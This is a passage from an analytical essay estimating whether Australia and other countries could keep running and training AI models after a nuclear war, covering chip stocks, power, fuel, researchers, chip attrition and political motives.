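Deliveries tend to lag behind announcements like these. Firmus planned to have 54,000 GB300s by mid-2026, three times as many as Epoch AI counts. American cloud companies also have AI chips in Australia but do not publish how many. Australia probably has between 50,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents today, or 0.3 to 0.9 percent of the world's stock.

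Data centre buildings would be easier to find in Australia than chips. Sean's *Australia Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) reports an industry count of 163 operating data centres with a combined capacity of 1.6 gigawatts. They use only about 27 percent of their capacity on average, according to w.media's *AEMO*, an article on forecasts by Australia's energy market operator. A government gathering scattered chips in one place could probably find a building with spare power and cooling.

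Australia's position could improve quickly if the war came later. KSL's *Nvidia plans major expansion of data centre capacity in Australia* reports that Nvidia and its local partners want to build up to 2 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2027. Reaching 2 gigawatts by then looks unlikely, since Sean's figures show only 0.1 gigawatts of new data centres starting up in the six months to September and 0.4 gigawatts under construction. But even a quarter of the planned capacity would be several times Australia's current AI capacity.

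### Electricity, fuel and researchers

Electricity would be Australia's smallest problem if nobody attacked its grid. The eastern power market has about 77 gigawatts of generating capacity, nearly 1,900 times what the chips in Melbourne need. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026) puts the electricity use of all Australian data centres at 5.2 terawatt-hours in the year to June 2026. That is only about 2 percent of the country's electricity.

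A nuclear winter would reduce solar and wind power, but Australia still gets a large share of its electricity from its own coal and gas. Many coal mines need diesel for their trucks, but Loy Yang, the largest mine in Victoria, uses electric excavators and conveyor belts that carry coal straight to power stations next door. Tasmania runs mostly on hydropower. Jehn and colleagues call the island a possible refuge within a refuge because it also has a mild climate and productive farms. The larger site Firmus is building there may therefore be in one of the better places on Earth to resume AI work.

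Liquid fuel is a much greater weakness. Smith (2026), in *Australia's liquid fuel security*, a briefing from the Australian Parliamentary Library, reports that 79 percent of the refined fuel Australians used in 2023–24 was imported. Two refineries made the rest, and only 17 percent of the oil they processed in 2025 was Australian. So only about 3.5 percent of the country's fuel was refined in Australia from Australian oil. Australia produces more oil than that but exports most of it because its refineries are built for heavier oil. They could probably process some of it in an emergency.

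In late October 2026, Australia had 34 days of diesel and 29 days of jet fuel, according to Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026). Macquarie University's *What happens when Australia's 36-day petrol supply runs out?* explains that the official figures include fuel on tankers heading for Australia, so some of that fuel may have been at sea. If the government cut diesel use to a quarter of normal, the diesel would last about four and a half months, which might be enough for one harvest.

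Xinhua's *Australia to establish 1-bln-liter reserves of jet fuel, diesel* (2026) reports that the government also plans a reserve of a billion litres of diesel and jet fuel. That is about six days of Australia's oil and fuel imports at the 2025 rate.

Australia did not run out of fuel during the Hormuz crisis of 2026. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) explained in May that several countries were still refining and exporting fuel. Nearly 60 percent of Australia's fuel imports come from South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. After a nuclear war, South Korea's refineries might be gone, and the other two countries might not get enough crude oil from the Middle East. But Singapore grows almost none of its own food and Malaysia imports a lot of grain, so both would have good reason to keep sending fuel to Australia, which has wheat and beef to sell.

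Australia has good university groups in machine learning, and Google, Canva and Atlassian all employ engineers in Sydney. Few of these people have worked on a frontier training run, perhaps a few dozen, though nobody has published a count. That would be enough to put Australia's delay near the shorter of the earlier estimates, which was two to five years for a bystander with plenty of chips. Some foreign researchers would be visiting when the war began, and others might come because Australia had food.

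### Running open-weight models

If the grid stayed up, Australia's AI data centres could keep running through the war. Customers of American chatbots would lose access as soon as the companies' servers or login systems failed, but local copies of open-weight models would still work.

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make most of the best open-weight models, which have recently been some months behind the best closed ones. People have downloaded the popular models millions of times, so universities and companies in Australia almost certainly have copies of many of them. The newest and largest might be on only a few machines there. Running a model also requires software, which programmers usually download from foreign servers only as needed. A government could store the best models and all the software needed to run them in advance for the price of a few hard drives.

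The models below are from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones are better but need broadly similar hardware. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Enough hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | About 65 GB | One H100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | About 405 GB in compressed form | A server with eight H100s |
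| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | About 700 GB | Four GB300s |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | About 1,000 GB | Two servers with eight H100s each |

The Melbourne site has as much computing power as 5,750 servers with eight H100s each. At 50 AI assistants per server, as assumed earlier for a surviving project, it could run nearly 290,000 at once, or about one for every hundred Australians. A tenth of the site would need around 4 megawatts and still provide far more help than the government could organise in the first few months.

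### Training on 50,000 chips

Suppose that Australia used 50,000 H100-class chips to train a new model, slightly more than the Melbourne site provides. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed, because it spends the rest of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations.

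The table compares this with earlier models. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates, since their makers have not published them.

| Model | Operations used in training | Australian run compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | About 550 times as large |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 50 times |
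| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | About a third |

The leading companies' largest runs in 2026 are probably several times the size of Grok 4's, so Australia could not match them. However, the Melbourne site could in principle repeat the final training of DeepSeek's V3 in under three days, compared with the roughly two months DeepSeek needed with 2,048 chips. If Australian researchers had the best published methods, a run of 1.7 × 10^26 operations should produce a much better model than companies got from the same amount of computing in 2024.

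A small team would do better to train the best open-weight model it had further than to start from scratch, because that model would already contain most of what a new one would learn. The team could, for instance, have the model attempt programming or engineering problems and reward correct answers. This takes fewer chips at once and can work with slower connections between them.

A full training run would also require skilled operators. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected failures stopped the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a run on 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour. The operators would have to save progress frequently, and after each failure find the broken part, replace it and restart within minutes. Companies have tools that automate most of this, but an Australian team might have to write its own.

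Training data would probably not be a major obstacle. A cleaned collection of text with about 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) takes up some 50 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Several such collections are public, and somebody in Australia probably has a copy of one.

### Ten years without new chips

In Meta's records, faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of the 419 interruptions. That is a failure rate of 1.3 percent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year.

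Nine percent is probably too high for permanent losses at first, because some of the failed chips would have worked again after a restart or repair. It may be too low later, since Meta's chips were new and no large cluster of H100s has yet run for ten years. The table starts with 50,000 chips and includes no deliveries.

| Chips lost each year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
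| 4.5 percent (half are repairable) | 43,500 | 39,700 | 31,600 |
| 9 percent | 37,700 | 31,200 | 19,500 |
| 9 percent for five years, then 18 percent | 37,700 | 31,200 | 11,600 |

In the middle case, the chips would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations over the ten years if they were used only for training. That is enough for about 24 runs of the size above, compared with 36 if no chips failed. The last run would take more than eight months instead of a hundred days. Losing chips at this rate would slow a project but not end it, and better methods from a decade of research could easily make up for a two- or threefold loss of computing power.

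Network switches, power supplies, pumps and disks may fail before the chips do, and one missing part can put a whole rack out of use. Technicians could strip some racks for parts to keep others running, as airlines do with old aircraft. They could also run the chips more slowly, which keeps them cooler, or leave some switched off as spares. The Melbourne site had 53 chillers by May 2026, more than its announced chips need, so it could lose several before it had to shut anything down.

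New chips would have to come from abroad, or from a surviving fab that could make older designs. Australia has research laboratories that can make small numbers of simple chips, but no commercial fab for AI processors. Building one would take longer than most of the country's existing chips would last.

### Other candidates

The table rates the main candidates over roughly the first five years after a war that puts 15 to 50 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere and stops most long-distance trade. The ratings are rough judgements. They treat every region except the United States and China as having escaped direct attack, which is optimistic for Europe.

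| Country or region | Food | Power | Existing chips | Chipmaking | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Good | Good | Fair | None | Fair |
| United States, surviving parts | Poor to fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| China, surviving parts | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Europe | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| India | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Gulf states | Poor | Good | Good | None | Poor |
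| Brazil | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Japan | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| South Korea | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |

The United States has so many chips that it could lose nearly all of them and still have more than Australia. If 5 percent survived, it would have about 620,000 H100-equivalents, more than 13 times as many as the Melbourne site. Five percent of China's chips would be about 86,000 H100-equivalents. But survivors would have to gather and power those chips during a famine, and the armed forces would probably want to use them first.

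Europe has hundreds of thousands of chips, good researchers and ASML's EUV machines. But Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, and most other European countries are in NATO, so a US–Russia war would probably hit much of the continent. If a US–China war stayed in Asia and North America, Europe might be the best place in the world to continue AI work. Switzerland is the neutral country that Jehn and colleagues mention most. It has hydropower and partly protected infrastructure, but it is too small to do much without its neighbours.

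India could feed most of its people in the cases considered here and has its own coal and a huge number of software engineers. A government programme had collected about 38,000 AI chips by 2025, and private companies have more. India's first large commercial fab is for 28 nm and older processes. Jehn and colleagues list the Asian monsoon regions as being at particular risk in a nuclear winter, so India's harvest may be less secure than it appears from the averages. India could also be drawn into its own war with Pakistan.

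The Gulf states have gas, money and a growing number of chips. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to an Emirati company and a Saudi one. If all 70,000 have arrived, they provide about as much computing power as 175,000 H100s. But the Gulf states import most of their food, get much of their drinking water from desalination plants, and have already had data centres damaged in a war.

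Brazil has a large food surplus and plenty of hydropower, but very few AI chips. It could move its harvest more easily than Australia could, because it has its own oil and cars that can run on ethanol from sugar cane. Jehn and colleagues note its high inequality and history of political instability, which would make it harder to ration food fairly.

South Korea is the most valuable country on the list if the war spares it, because it can make both advanced processors and the memory they need. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply it with more than 260,000 chips over several years. Japan would mainly contribute chipmaking machines and chemicals. Neither country can feed itself. South Korea gets around 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear reactors, which can run for a year or more between refuellings, while Japan depends more on imported coal and gas.

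The ratings change a lot once two of these countries trade. Australia is already Japan's largest supplier of coal and natural gas, and South Korea is Australia's largest supplier of refined fuel. Australia could send South Korea grain to feed its people and gas to power its fabs, and South Korea could send back diesel and chips. The ships would need crews, fuel and a safe route, but the voyage avoids the Middle East and North America. Together, Australia and South Korea would have everything in the table except a supplier of new EUV machines. The Gulf states would also be useful partners, since they have crude oil and need food.

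### Who would want to resume?

Private companies would probably not restart training on their own. Firmus has borrowed through a $10 billion debt facility led by Blackstone, an American investment firm, and the Melbourne site has a contract with a large global cloud customer. After a nuclear war, both the lender and the customer might no longer exist. The government would have to take over the site, pay the staff and decide how to use it.

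Fear would be one motive for Australia to resume AI work. Boyd and Wilson warn that its food could attract invaders as well as refugees. With 28 million people to defend a continent, Australia would want drones, surveillance and code-breaking, and AI could help with all three. It would also worry that a surviving power was building better systems. The old argument that war speeds up computing is stronger for a country with its industry intact, but the armed forces might be content with existing models.

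A more practical reason to resume AI work is that it could help Australia recover. Many machines in Australian factories, farms and power stations depend on software from foreign companies that might no longer exist. AI agents could rewrite that software, design replacement parts for local workshops and help a technician repair a machine that only a visiting German engineer had ever serviced. Existing models can do much of this. A government would have a good reason to train a better one when existing models kept failing at a problem, such as controlling a chemical plant that had to use unfamiliar ingredients.

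A data centre would compete with other needs for people and fuel more than for electricity. The 41 megawatts in Melbourne could power food production for about 110,000 people by the method described earlier, but Australia's farms would produce enough food. The site's electricians and cooling engineers would be harder to spare than its electricity. Still, a few hundred skilled people is a small number for a whole country, and a government could justify keeping them at the site if the data centre was visibly helping to keep hospitals and water supplies running.

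People might also turn against AI, especially if they believed that a race to build it had caused the war or that AI had helped to start it. Data centres are already unpopular in places. In October 2026, according to Sean, councils in the state of Victoria called for a moratorium on new ones over grievances much smaller than a nuclear war. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power and their government closed the country's reactors.

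The history of nuclear weapons gives less reason to hope that a catastrophe would make governments stop developing AI. The Soviet Union, Britain and France all built their own bombs after Hiroshima, largely because they did not want to depend on other countries' restraint. Survivors might agree to ban large training runs, and the ban would be easier to enforce than it would be today because so few big clusters would be left. But any country with enough chips could restart development by refusing the ban, so even those that saw AI as their best protection would have to accept it.
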